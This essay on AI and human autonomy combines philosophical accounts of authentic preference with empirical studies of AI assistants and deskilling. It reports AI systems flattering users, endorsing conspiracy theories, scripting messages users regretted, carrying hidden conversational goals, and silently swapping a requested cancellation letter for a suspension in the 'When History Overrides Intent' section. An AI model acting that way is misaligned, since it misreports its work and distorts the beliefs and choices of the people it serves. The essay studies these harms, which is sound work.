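For John Christman, whether a desire is authentic depends partly on how it developed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes two versions of his account. In the earlier version, a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. In the later version, a desire is authentic if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on how it arose. Being alienated means judging the desire negatively or having a negative emotional reaction to it.

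The two versions can give different answers about Tom. If someone had explained the ranking to him in the autumn, when he still longed for a museum, he would have objected and gone straight to page nine. By the earlier test, then, his new preference is not authentic. If someone explains it to him in the spring, he may shrug and say that it worked out well. He then passes the later test, although his calm may be a result of the adaptation. Christman requires that nothing distort the person's reflection, so a defender could reply that Tom's reflection in the spring doesn't count. But the defender would then have to say what makes it distorted, which is the same problem Dworkin faced.

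Prunkl concludes from Christman's later account that, to find out whether a system is manipulative, researchers have to test whether users endorse their decisions when given the chance to reflect. Observing what users do isn't enough. Researchers could show some of the job website's users which vacancies the ranking had pushed down and ask whether they still wanted the jobs they had applied for. Tom's example suggests asking them both before and after their tastes have had time to change.

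Paul Benson objected that Christman's test misses some influences because people have absorbed them so deeply. He described a successful eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about her looks and spends a lot of time and money on them. She has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance so thoroughly that she would not have resisted it even if she had noticed herself coming to believe it.

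Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Covert influence undermines autonomy, and an influence is covert when it explains a person's commitment only as long as she doesn't know about it. This test doesn't depend on how she happens to react. Colburn borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and people leave their seats wanting some. They think they want it because it is delicious. Once they learn about the advertisements, they must either find another reason to want ice cream or see the desire as an intrusion.

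Tom's preference fails this test. He says he avoids museums because they are gloomy, but he believes this only because he thinks no museum would hire him. If he recognised that, he could no longer sincerely give the gloom as his reason. Things would be different if he had told himself, "There is little museum work around here and I have rent to pay, so I will learn to like what I can get." Elster called this character planning, and Colburn thinks it can strengthen autonomy because the person knows what he is doing.

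Influence can also be unconscious without being covert. Hunger, for example, arises without a decision but doesn't threaten autonomy. If the website showed Tom a job managing a bakery, which he had never considered, and he liked it for the early finish, he could learn everything about the algorithm and still have the same reason to want the job. Colburn's test is therefore especially useful for recommenders, because it separates discovering something new from settling for the options shown. It also places part of the problem in Tom's own thinking, since the site hid the museum jobs but his dismissal of them was his own sour grapes.

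### Servile wishes and narrow options

Some philosophers think that certain preferences can't be autonomous, however a person came by them. Their standard example is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career and counts her own interests as less important than his. She has no second thoughts about this, so by Frankfurt's test she seems autonomous. Frankfurt's theory is procedural, meaning that autonomy depends on how a person relates to her desires, whatever those desires are. Strongly substantive theories limit what a person can autonomously want, for example by ruling out a preference for subservience. Weakly substantive theories require certain attitudes to oneself, such as self-respect.

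Natalie Stoljar, who has defended a substantive view, argues that Benson's student may count as autonomous even if autonomy requires a sense of self-worth. The student may pursue beauty treatments with confidence because she believes that the fashion industry's standards rightly apply to her. If a video feed taught her those standards, a strongly substantive theorist could say that it had damaged her autonomy, whatever she felt about it. The same theorist would not object to what Tom wants, because coordinating projects is not servile. Critics reply that these theorists confuse ruling oneself with ruling oneself well.

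On Marina Oshana's account, autonomy depends on a person's circumstances. Autonomous people have actual power and authority over the important matters in their lives. The Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, whether or not she wants to be. A newly released prisoner who would rather go back is autonomous, because nobody directs his life any more. Tom's change of heart about museums therefore has no bearing on his autonomy. He keeps it if he can leave the website and look elsewhere. If every employer in the region hired through that one site and he had no say in how it treated him, he would lose some of it, even if he still dreamed of the museum.

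This captures something that the other theories miss. But respect for autonomy is a common reason not to interfere with people for their own good, and if people who live under oppression lack autonomy by definition, they seem to lose that protection when they may need it most. Serene Khader argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that accounts of this kind lead to perverse conclusions when people use them to limit paternalism. One remedy is to separate basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal that few if any people reach. Even if Tom falls short of the ideal, no one else gains the right to choose his job.

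Joseph Raz also thinks autonomy takes more than a sound mind. He imagines a woman alone on a desert island, constantly hunted by a wild animal, and denies that she is autonomous because her options are so limited. Tom is better off, but two hundred nearly identical vacancies are still a poor range of options. How good his options are depends largely on whether the museum jobs count as available when he doesn't know about them. It seems reasonable to count them if an ordinary search would turn them up, but not if Tom would have to work around the software to find them.

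Diana Meyers distinguishes episodic autonomy, the ability to decide well in particular situations, from programmatic autonomy, the ability to decide the major questions of one's life. Tom has also lost some programmatic autonomy if he compares salaries and commuting times with great care but never considers whether he wants this kind of work at all.

In *Relational autonomy*, Catriona Mackenzie proposes to stop treating these theories as rivals and distinguishes self-determination, self-governance and self-authorisation. Self-determination requires the freedom and opportunity to make and carry out important choices, which is Raz and Oshana's concern. Self-governance requires the skills and capacities to make those choices, which is the subject of procedural theories. Self-authorisation means regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life. In these terms, Tom has suffered mainly in self-governance.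 His self-determination is intact as long as he has other ways to find work, and his self-authorisation is intact unless he comes to think that the website knows better than he does what would suit him.

Mackenzie adds that the dimensions affect one another. If Tom did come to trust the website's judgement over his own, he would probably stop looking elsewhere, and his real options would shrink. Her scheme describes his situation better than any single theory does. But it doesn't settle whether someone strong in one dimension and weak in another is autonomous overall, which a regulator may need to know.

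### How a filter can increase self-control

Recommenders don't have to be as bad as Tom's example suggests. Without ranking, he might face thousands of vacancies in no useful order. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point out that people have limited attention and memory, and may find it easier to choose in line with their goals when a system filters out irrelevant options. Like Cavalli, they reject the ideal of a self free of outside influence, and cite decades of research suggesting that surroundings shape even apparently rational choices without people noticing. Even without a recommender, Tom might apply for the first job a friend mentioned.

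Catena, Tummolini and Santucci (2025), in *Human autonomy with AI in the loop*, base their case on Daniel Dennett's idea that autonomy is self-control. Dennett borrowed his notion of freedom from engineering, where a degree of freedom is one independent way a system can move. The essay *autonomy freedom and control* gives the example of a robotic arm with five degrees of freedom, which can turn on its base, bend at three joints, and open and close its pincer. A person's degrees of freedom are all the things she could do next. There are far too many to consider, so she needs some way of managing them to get what she wants.

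Catena and colleagues argue that a recommender can affect self-control in two opposite ways. It can increase a person's control over her decisions by filtering information. It can also act as a remote control, steering her from outside by fixing some of her degrees of freedom, much as someone might lock one joint of an arm.

A recommender that narrows a user's options can increase or reduce his control. Suppose Tom tells a job website that he wants part-time museum work within an hour of home, and it shows him twelve vacancies. He sees fewer options than before but has more control over his search. If the site instead shows him twelve coordination jobs because those employers pay for prominence, he also sees fewer options, but the employers are directing his search. It is more useful to ask whose purposes the filter serves, and whether Tom can change its settings when his purposes change,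 than to count the options.

Catena and colleagues extend the argument to generative models, which can select and suggest like a recommender but also produce new information. They think this opens new possibilities for creative autonomy. Generative models could plausibly help with decisions too. Meyers counts introspection and imagination among the skills that autonomy requires. She praises education programmes that exercise them, including one that invited women to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. Tom could ask a chatbot to describe an ordinary Tuesday in a museum's education department, or to question him about why he had gone off the idea. A good friend might do the same, but Tom may not have one who knows about museums.

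Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?*, agree with Prunkl that AI and human autonomy need not conflict, and blame most of the tension on design features that could be changed, such as a lack of transparency. They are right, but a company that earns money from clicks may have little reason to change those features, and users may not demand it. The essay *When AI shapes our choices without us noticing* describes an "autonomy paradox" in which personalised choices make people feel more autonomous while subtly steering them. Experiments are needed to determine how often AI systems distort people's values in practice.

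A system can also wrong people even if it fails to steer them. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish being autonomous from having a right to be treated as autonomous. If the company used the website to try to trick Tom into applying for a job and he noticed, his decision would still be his own, but the company would have treated him as someone to exploit.

### Choosing to defer

Suppose the website now offers an assistant that picks one vacancy and advises Tom to take it. Tom finds choosing miserable, so he decides always to follow its advice. Sahlgren and Laitinen call this "cognitive heteronomy", willingly deferring to another instead of forming one's own judgement. They count it as a violation of autonomy and want designers to discourage it. But they also want people to keep their "meta-autonomy", the ability to decide when to decide, and a person who may never decide to defer has little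 of it. They ease the tension by allowing that some tasks matter less for autonomy than others, and that other considerations can override these violations in particular cases.

A procedural theorist can accept Tom's decision as autonomous. Friedman points out that people may value other things more than their own future autonomy, and can knowingly give some of it up. A theory that ruled this out would reserve autonomy for ways of life that the theorist approves of, and would exclude nuns and soldiers. Oshana would answer that a person under another's direction lacks autonomy however freely she accepted it. Both can be right, because someone may enter a monastery by a fully autonomous decision and have less autonomy once inside. Colburn mentions that a person who has tried and failed to change his own preferences might knowingly let an expert in covert influence change them, using methods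 hidden from him.

The reasons for deferring matter a great deal. If Tom knows from experience that he is bad at comparing pension schemes, relying on a good calculator shows sound judgement. But Benson describes a woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her excitable temperament as an illness. She trusts him and the medical establishment behind him, and comes to believe she is incompetent. Her reasoning is intact, but Benson argues she has lost autonomy because she has lost her sense of her own worth. If Tom handed his decisions to a chatbot after it had spent months telling him he makes poor ones, his deference would have a similar origin.

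Andrea Westlund's account suggests another check. She holds that autonomous people are disposed to answer for their commitments when others challenge them. She imagines two women who accept a subordinate place in a fundamentalist community. Only one is prepared to respond to critics, and Westlund regards only her as autonomous, even if the critics never persuade her. By this check, Tom should be able to explain why he follows the assistant in this matter and to take seriously a friend who thinks he shouldn't. He doesn't have to be able to reproduce the assistant's reasoning, just as patients can usually say why they trust a surgeon without being able to perform the operation.

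How far the deference extends also matters. Hill's Deferential Wife defers to her husband in everything, not just in some areas in return for his deference in others, and she hardly forms interests of her own. A person who lets software choose their route to work is far from deferring this broadly, but would come closer by letting it choose their job.

Finally, Tom has to be able to stop following the assistant's advice. He needs the practical power to do so, which Oshana emphasises, and enough judgement to notice when the advice has become bad, which years of deferring may weaken. He also needs something to compare the advice with. If the assistant shows him only the vacancy it has picked, he may never see a reason to reject its advice, even if he is free to do so at any time.

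## How AI assistants affect users' beliefs, values and choices

Theories of autonomy can explain what would be wrong with a chatbot that talked Maya into a grudge, but not how often such things happen. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

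### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. This does not depend on how much power she has in general. A millionaire who is deceived about his situation is disempowered in this sense, while a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values within it may not be.

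They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Her values would be distorted if she knew what the forest was worth but was unconsciously pressured during the conversation to put economic needs first. Or she might see the forest accurately and want to protect it, but have no time to write to the planners. If she asks an assistant to draft her comment and the text doesn't express her position, only her action is distorted.

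Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers could not measure disempowerment directly. They instead measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether distortion could happen in that kind of conversation. Doctors have this potential with every patient because they control prescriptions and explain the illness, but most do no harm with it.

One Claude model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A stronger model then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for beliefs, values and actions separately. For beliefs, "severe" meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information. For values, it meant that the user systematically left moral judgements to Claude, and for actions, that she handed over many decisions in different parts of her life. Anthropic gives the approximate rates in its summary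 of the study:

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at these rates a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind (nearer 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary), as did roughly 5% of those on health and on society and culture. In software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations, the rate was below 1%. Such potential was also more common when users were in distress, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it, or inclined to treat it as an authority.

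Of the three scales, the one for beliefs mainly measures what Claude did, while those for values and actions mostly measure how much the user delegated to it. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or misaligned actions. But a user who regularly asks Claude what to write, and gets what she would have wanted to say, still adds to the count.

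The ratings are also rough. To check them, one person labelled 50 conversations for the three kinds of distortion and four risk factors. The model chose the same level as this person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy, since even a program that always answered "mild" would do so for everything except "severe". The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

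### Messages that users regretted

In conversations where Claude might have distorted a user's actions, it most often wrote a complete script for them, usually for a personal relationship. In one group of conversations, many of them 50 or 100 exchanges long, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, chose the emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending. Users accepted the text with few or no changes and came back for the next instruction.

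In one group of about 50 transcripts, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached them on, and often regretted it at once. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of all conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%, or about 720. Some of those users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of them expressed no regret.

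Both figures are probably too low, because few people who regret a message will go back and tell the software that wrote it. Regret is also imperfect evidence that a message was inauthentic. People regret letters they wrote themselves, and someone whose former partner has just blocked her has a motive to disown what she sent. But "it wasn't me" is stronger evidence than disappointment, because the user is objecting to the message itself as well as its result.

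Because Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, the researchers studied the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months, so the new models can't fully explain it.

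Users also brought up sensitive subjects more often, but this doesn't fully explain the increase either, because the share rose within those subjects too. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of users who leave feedback may have changed. If models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users would leave a thumbs-down to complain about broken code, and personal conversations would make up more of the remaining feedback. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations.

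### What users approve of

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to rated conversations in general, whether the potential concerned beliefs, values or actions. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, which is unsurprising because those signs often consisted of regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs approved at an above-average rate.

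These ratings matter because developers train assistants partly on what people like. They collect human judgements of different answers, train a "preference model" to predict those judgements, and adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. If people like answers that encourage them to depend on the assistant, training could make such answers more common, even if no one intended it.

Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models for this tendency. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, for instance by asking the model to make a moral decision for the user, and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then had the preference model pick the best answer from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering answers among those picked did not rise or fall substantially as the sets grew, which suggests that the preference model neither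 strongly favoured nor strongly disfavoured them.

This preference model therefore seems less likely than raw thumbs-up ratings to reward dependence, but it doesn't correct the problem. The test was weakened by its use of another Claude model to judge which answers were disempowering, because that model sometimes judged identical advice differently if a phrase like "but you know best" followed. An assistant trained on such judgements might learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

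The researchers offer two interpretations of users' approval. Developers may be measuring momentary satisfaction and missing people's longer-term interests. Or people may have a robust desire to defer, in which case the ratings correctly reflect what they want. A user who asks for a script because she finds such messages agonising may have good reason to be glad of it, and philosophers disagree about whether choosing to defer in this way compromises her autonomy.

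Approval is a bad training signal for beliefs on either reading. Someone who wants to defer to Claude about a strange noise in her car presumably wants the truth about it, and if Claude has misled her, she can't take that into account when she rates the conversation. The two readings are harder to separate for actions. The best evidence would be what users thought of their messages a month later, which a rating given during the conversation can't capture. Both readings could be correct, because a widespread wish to defer would make training on approval produce dependence.

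*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) shows a similar gap between accuracy and approval. The experiment compared four versions of one OpenAI model: one told to put accuracy before agreement, two told to flatter the user to different degrees, and one given no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first still ended with the right one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions and 9% for the most flattering.

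Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the accurate version 3.7 for respect and the most flattering one 4.5. They were also less satisfied with the accurate version than with any other, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. People changed their opinions in roughly 37% of discussions, with little difference between versions. But they lost confidence in their opinions after 14% of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 4% with the ordinary one.

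Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in separate tests, so these participants did not knowingly prefer falsehoods. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement. If so, developers could fix much of the problem by making accurate assistants kinder. Neither flattering version earned significantly better ratings than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with users so often.

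### Writing and deliberating with a model

An experiment with a comparison group can show what users would have believed without the chatbot, which a transcript can't. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments that Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his team published in March 2026. More than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote unaided, while others were shown ways to finish their sentences by an AI program that the researchers had biased towards one side. If someone typed "In my view," the program might suggest a constitutional argument against executions.

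Afterwards, the views of people who had seen the suggestions were almost half a point closer to the program's position on a five-point scale. People who had accepted none of the suggestions also moved toward that position. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. According to Scientific American, warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

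*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people who wrote with an opinionated assistant, suggests how this might work. It reports that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but that the assistant had filtered which ideas they considered. Similarly, Tom judged each vacancy on the job website for himself but never saw the museums. This filtering would also explain why rejecting every suggestion offers little protection, since a writer has to read an argument to reject it and may not think of the opposing one. However, the study was not designed to establish cause and effect.

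Checking a finished draft may not protect people much either. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their opinions on political proposals, and an AI model turned each opinion into a paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraph until it reflected what they thought, but participants changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly. As with light editing at work, this may be because the drafts were good or because people checked them carelessly.

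Influence can also be beneficial, since people should sometimes change their minds when they learn something relevant. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls to tell good influence from bad. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Organisers record the participants' opinions before and after. People can accept this comparison without agreeing on which opinions are correct, as long as they agree that deliberative polling is a fair way to change them.

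Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six ordinary chatbots, none of which had been told to persuade. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a policy topic from an earlier poll, and the rest discussed travel. Of those who discussed policy, 44% said the conversation had changed their views. The average person's answers moved by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10, although some of that is noise, because people seldom answer the same question identically twice. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, but this pattern did not appear among those who had talked about travel.

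The similar results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the process was similar. Someone could reach the same opinion on carbon emissions by weighing the evidence or because a chatbot sounded confident. The polls also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the chatbots did not. Perhaps that requires people to meet someone who disagrees with them.

Warnings can make a chatbot that argues for one side less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which a chatbot tried to change their political views. Before the conversation, some participants read a short notice that developers or others can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. People without the notice moved about 8 points out of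 100 towards the chatbot's side, and the notice cut this shift by roughly half. Telling people which side the chatbot would take, in addition to the notice, made no further detectable difference. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 2,144 Americans, in which ChatGPT was less persuasive after researchers warned people that it leaned towards the opposing party.

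It is unclear why a warning would work in conversation but not against autocomplete. The warnings were worded differently, and nobody seems to have compared the two settings directly. One plausible reason is that a suspicious person can argue with a chatbot that is openly making a case. An autocomplete suggestion finishes her own sentence, so it doesn't look like an attempt to persuade her, and she may find it hard to discount an argument she half believes is her own.

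An assistant can also change what people do without first persuading them. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) gave 360 Americans a fictional $10,000 investment in a start-up and had them use a scripted assistant to write a letter supporting it. The lead investor then withdrew $6,000. All the participants decided to pull out and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and didn't mention the difference.

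Of these 60 people, 45 sent the letter. The 60 were no more likely than people who had received the letter they asked for to say that the assistant had questioned their decision. Eleven of the 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they now preferred to suspend, but the letter may not have changed all their minds, because 43% of the people who received the correct letter also ended up preferring suspension. When the assistant openly objected, fewer people sent a letter, but every letter they sent was a cancellation.

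The money was imaginary, and participants could request changes to the letter but not edit it themselves. But real models do make such substitutions. Yang had six models help a simulated company founder think through a stock-market listing. The founder then decided against listing and asked for an e-mail telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the model's e-mail presented the decision as a pause or a delay.

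### Manipulation without a manipulator

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Because it is hidden, it differs from persuasion, which gives people reasons openly, and from coercion, which the victim can hardly miss. The biased autocomplete fits this definition well because participants didn't notice the bias, and it exploited the ordinary tendency to weigh whatever considerations are in view. A chatbot that argues for a policy is closer to persuasion, unless it conceals that someone has instructed it to argue for one side.

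People can react differently when they discover a hidden influence. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion called Day, which had a hidden goal for each conversation. When the researchers revealed the goals, some participants felt empowered, while others felt disenchanted and manipulated. By Colburn's test of whether an influence would still work if the person discovered it, the same hidden goal might undermine one person's autonomy but not another's.

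It is harder to say whether Claude's habit of agreeing with people is manipulation. Anthropic says that the users in its study were "not being passively manipulated", because they asked for verdicts and scripts and Claude provided them. But users can ask for an opinion without seeing how it influences them. If Maya asks whether Tom is being unfair, she may not realise that Claude would have sided with Tom if he had told the story. The influence is then hidden, and it works through her wish for reassurance, a common weakness. However, nobody seems to have meant to mislead her.

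Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat manipulation as intentional, so on their view this would not count as manipulation. The philosopher Michael Klenk has proposed a looser standard, on which manipulators need not be secretive. They are careless, choosing whatever influence works without caring whether it helps the other person see good reasons. An assistant trained only to win approval comes close to this description, whether or not it has intentions.

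What an assistant's developers know also matters. A company that trains on approval ratings without realising that they can reward misleading answers has made a mistake. If it learns this and continues because approval keeps customers, it is knowingly profiting from a weakness in its users, even if no employee wanted Maya to think badly of Tom. That seems close enough to manipulation to deserve similar blame. But Maya's autonomy doesn't depend on whether the company is to blame. If she resents Tom only because a chatbot kept agreeing with her, her resentment is no more authentic if that happened by accident than if the company intended it.

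## How decision support affects skill and judgement

A doctor may use the same AI system for the same kind of decision thousands of times, and her judgement in that field could slowly get worse without affecting the rest of her life. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) therefore deals with domain-specific autonomy, the capacity for self-governed action within a particular field of skill. Its concern is decision support, where a person uses a system's output but still makes the decision herself.

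Domain-specific autonomy has two components. The first is skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements in a field. The second is authentic value-formation, the ability to form values in that field that are really one's own, such as a radiologist's view of how many false alarms are worth one early diagnosis.

### How a system can undermine a professional's judgement

Using a tool skilfully includes knowing when to distrust it. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong. A radiologist pauses an MRI scan when she sees the patient breathe, because she knows the images will be inaccurate. Most AI systems give no comparable sign that something is wrong, and some report high confidence in answers that are far from correct. Buijsman and colleagues argue that this disrupts metacognition, people's monitoring of their own thinking. Without a cue to stop and think, users rely on the system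 too much or too little.

One example is NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids is addicted to them. Suppose a woman with a broken wrist asks for an opioid. The software screens all her past medication purchases and finds a lot of painkillers. She bought them for her dog, but the software doesn't take that into account and flags her as a likely addict. To her doctor, this warning looks like a correct one. If he accepts it, he refuses her a drug that by his own standards she should have.

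If the doctor asks about the purchases instead, the patient can explain them, and he can set the warning aside. But doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises may be labelled overprescribers, and can then lose their licence or be prosecuted. So even when he correctly judges that the software is wrong, he may refuse her the prescription because he lacks the power to act on that judgement.

Buijsman and colleagues think that professional values can also shift unnoticed. They hold that a change in someone's values is authentic only if she could become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. In an example from the philosopher Karlan, a manager committed to fairness uses a biased filter to cut 250 job applicants to five or six. She has acted against her values without knowing it. If she did this for years, she might also adopt the filter's criteria for a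 good candidate.

There is little evidence for that last step. In a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making more errors after they stopped using it. A bias can therefore persist without the tool, at least for one further task. But these people had learned to misclassify images, which is quite different from adopting a new value. Buijsman and colleagues also cite an experiment with an opinionated writing assistant, similar to the autocomplete studies. They present the slow drift of professional values as a hypothesis.

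### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

Loss of competence is easier to measure. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before the software was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

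The two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, and they did not report how long doctors spent looking. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, so detection should have risen rather than fallen. However, the ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives a detection rate of 25.3% for colonoscopies with the software on, which is also below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved before they had it. That gap could easily be chance, but if the later patients had fewer adenomas, part of the fall in unaided detection was not due to a loss of skill.

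A Norwegian trial co-authored by Yuichi Mori, the senior author of the Polish study, found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

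| Doctors | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using the software. Neither group was detectably better or worse afterwards than at the start. The study could have missed a modest loss, though. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

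Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) complicates this explanation. It studied a Japanese centre that had the software in half of its examination rooms, so doctors there also worked with and without AI over the same period. Their detection without the software did not decline over three years. However, Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors naturally improve over that long, which could hide a loss.

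The evidence of deskilling in colonoscopy comes from one before-and-after comparison, and two other studies do not support that finding. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

Any loss also has to be weighed against what patients gain. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which the software raised detection among both strong and weak doctors. Mori suggests that earlier trials may have exaggerated this benefit, because using AI may already have made the doctors in them worse at working without it. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths.

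### Learning a skill with an assistant

Beginners who use AI may never acquire the skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution, but they did not finish significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

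Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything finished fastest and scored 39% on average. Seven asked it only conceptual questions and scored 65%, about as well as people without AI. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result scored 86%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the keener programmers may have asked better questions.

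Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar pattern among 55 computer science students who solved three exercises with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code (89% against 69%) but remembered less about it when quizzed two days later (39% against 52%). By then, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users could not recall a single line they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 others. The ChatGPT users had also spent less time on the exercises (16 minutes against 24). Many of the quiz questions were about details of these programs, which someone can forget and still be able to program.

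Other learners gained from AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without it. The researchers estimate that about a fifth of this gain came from students breaking the test rules, which the AI group did more often. A week later the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Across 14 other experiments, access to AI raised later unaided scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations.

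The instructions may explain much of this disagreement. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for how well they did. People who want to learn have more reason than people in a hurry to ask AI for explanations instead of a finished product. In the student experiment, only 9% of the AI users used it purely to do the work for them. The AI users' essays were much better than the control group's at first, but a week later, without AI, the advantage had gone. Many workplaces probably resemble the programmers' situation more than the students'.

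Two larger trials also differ in who did the practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with about a thousand school pupils in which a standard GPT-4 tutor improved practice work in mathematics by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. In the other trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI system assessed and coached them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

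A person's results with AI are a poor guide to what they can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who lost access to AI solved fewer logic puzzles per minute than their results with AI had suggested. Those who had asked for help also did worse afterwards than those who hadn't, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

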